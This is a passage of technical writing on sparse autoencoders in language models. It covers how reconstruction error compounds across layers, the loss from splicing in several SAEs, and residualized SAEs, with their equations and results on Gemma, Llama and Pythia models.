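In Gemma 2 9B, 21% to 51% of the initial divergence disappeared by the last layer, depending on the type of noise. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, almost none disappeared for most types of noise, and the divergence grew with depth. In Llama-3-8B, the divergence was on average 5.3 times as large in the last third of the network as in the first third.

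Compounding doesn't seem to be the main influence on added loss in Llama. If it were, early SAEs should do the most damage, but in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, added loss rises from layer 7 to layer 23. Typos differ from SAE errors because they change the tokens themselves and can alter the meaning of the text. Divergence is also a poor substitute for loss. Labiosa and colleagues found that divergence at the last layer only weakly predicted whether the model would fail.

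A more direct test would add errors of the same relative size, distributed like the real activations, at each layer of a model. Differences in how much the loss rises would then show how strongly the remaining layers respond to the error, unaffected by differences between SAEs.

### Several SAEs at once

Compounding is much easier to see when researchers splice in several SAEs at once, as Chen and colleagues did with the wide Llama Scope SAEs. The model's loss was 3.55 with three SAEs, at layers 10, 20 and 30, and 7.83 with seven, at every fourth layer from 4 to 28. The number of SAEs alone doesn't determine the damage, since five SAEs, at layers 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30, gave a loss of almost 10. Low-rank changes to the model reduced the loss with seven SAEs to 2.78.

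Later SAEs learned to reconstruct normal activations, but here they receive activations that earlier SAEs have altered. They also use latents to represent information that earlier dictionaries have already encoded.

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, tried to remove that repetition. They chose several layers of a model and fitted a linear map, plus a constant, from each chosen layer to the next. The SAE at the later layer then learned only what the map couldn't predict:

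$$r_{m+1}=x_{m+1}-(A_m x_m+c_m),\qquad \hat x_{m+1}=A_m\hat x_m+c_m+\hat r_{m+1}.$$

The second equation adds the predicted part back to reconstruct the full activation. These are called residualized SAEs. All the dictionaries in the comparison had 65,536 latents per layer.

Residualized SAEs explained less variance than ordinary SAEs at every L0 tested on layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B (0.780 to 0.864, compared with 0.823 to 0.902). With all four layers replaced in one run, ordinary SAEs gave lower loss when few latents were active. At L0 values of 160 and 320, residualized SAEs gave lower loss despite explaining less variance.

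Poduval and colleagues spliced SAE reconstructions into sets of four, five and seven layers of Gemma 2 9B, with an L0 of 160 per layer. Ordinary SAEs raised the loss by between 1.591 and 2.371, and residualized ones raised it by between 0.743 and 1.093. They don't break these results down by layer, but a second test, in which every SAE reads clean activations from a run without splices, helps show where the added loss comes from. Each splice overwrites the whole residual stream, so the output in this test depends only on the reconstruction at the last chosen layer, which is layer 26 in all three sets. The residualized SAEs then raised the loss by only 0.026 to 0.058. More than nine tenths of their added loss in the first test therefore comes from errors that earlier splices pass on to later SAEs.

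The joint damage can nevertheless be smaller than the sum of the parts. For a set of layers $S$, Poduval and colleagues calculate

$$\text{OI}(S)=\Delta_S-\sum_{\ell\in S}\Delta_{\{\ell\}} ,$$

the added loss from replacing all the layers minus the total from replacing each one alone. For ordinary SAEs on Pythia-1.4B, this was strongly negative, especially at low L0. One plausible reason is saturation, since an SAE that has already ruined most of the predictions leaves less for the next one to ruin. Residualized SAEs came much closer to zero at L0 values of 80 and above, which makes their combined effect easier to predict from single layers.

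Their advantage may come partly from a larger effective L0. The reconstruction at each layer includes the mapped reconstruction from the layer before, so it also uses every latent that contributed to that earlier reconstruction. At the fourth chosen layer of Pythia-1.4B, it can therefore use up to four times as many active latents as an ordinary SAE. Giving the ordinary SAE at that layer the same total number of active latents would test how much of the gain comes from removing repeated information.
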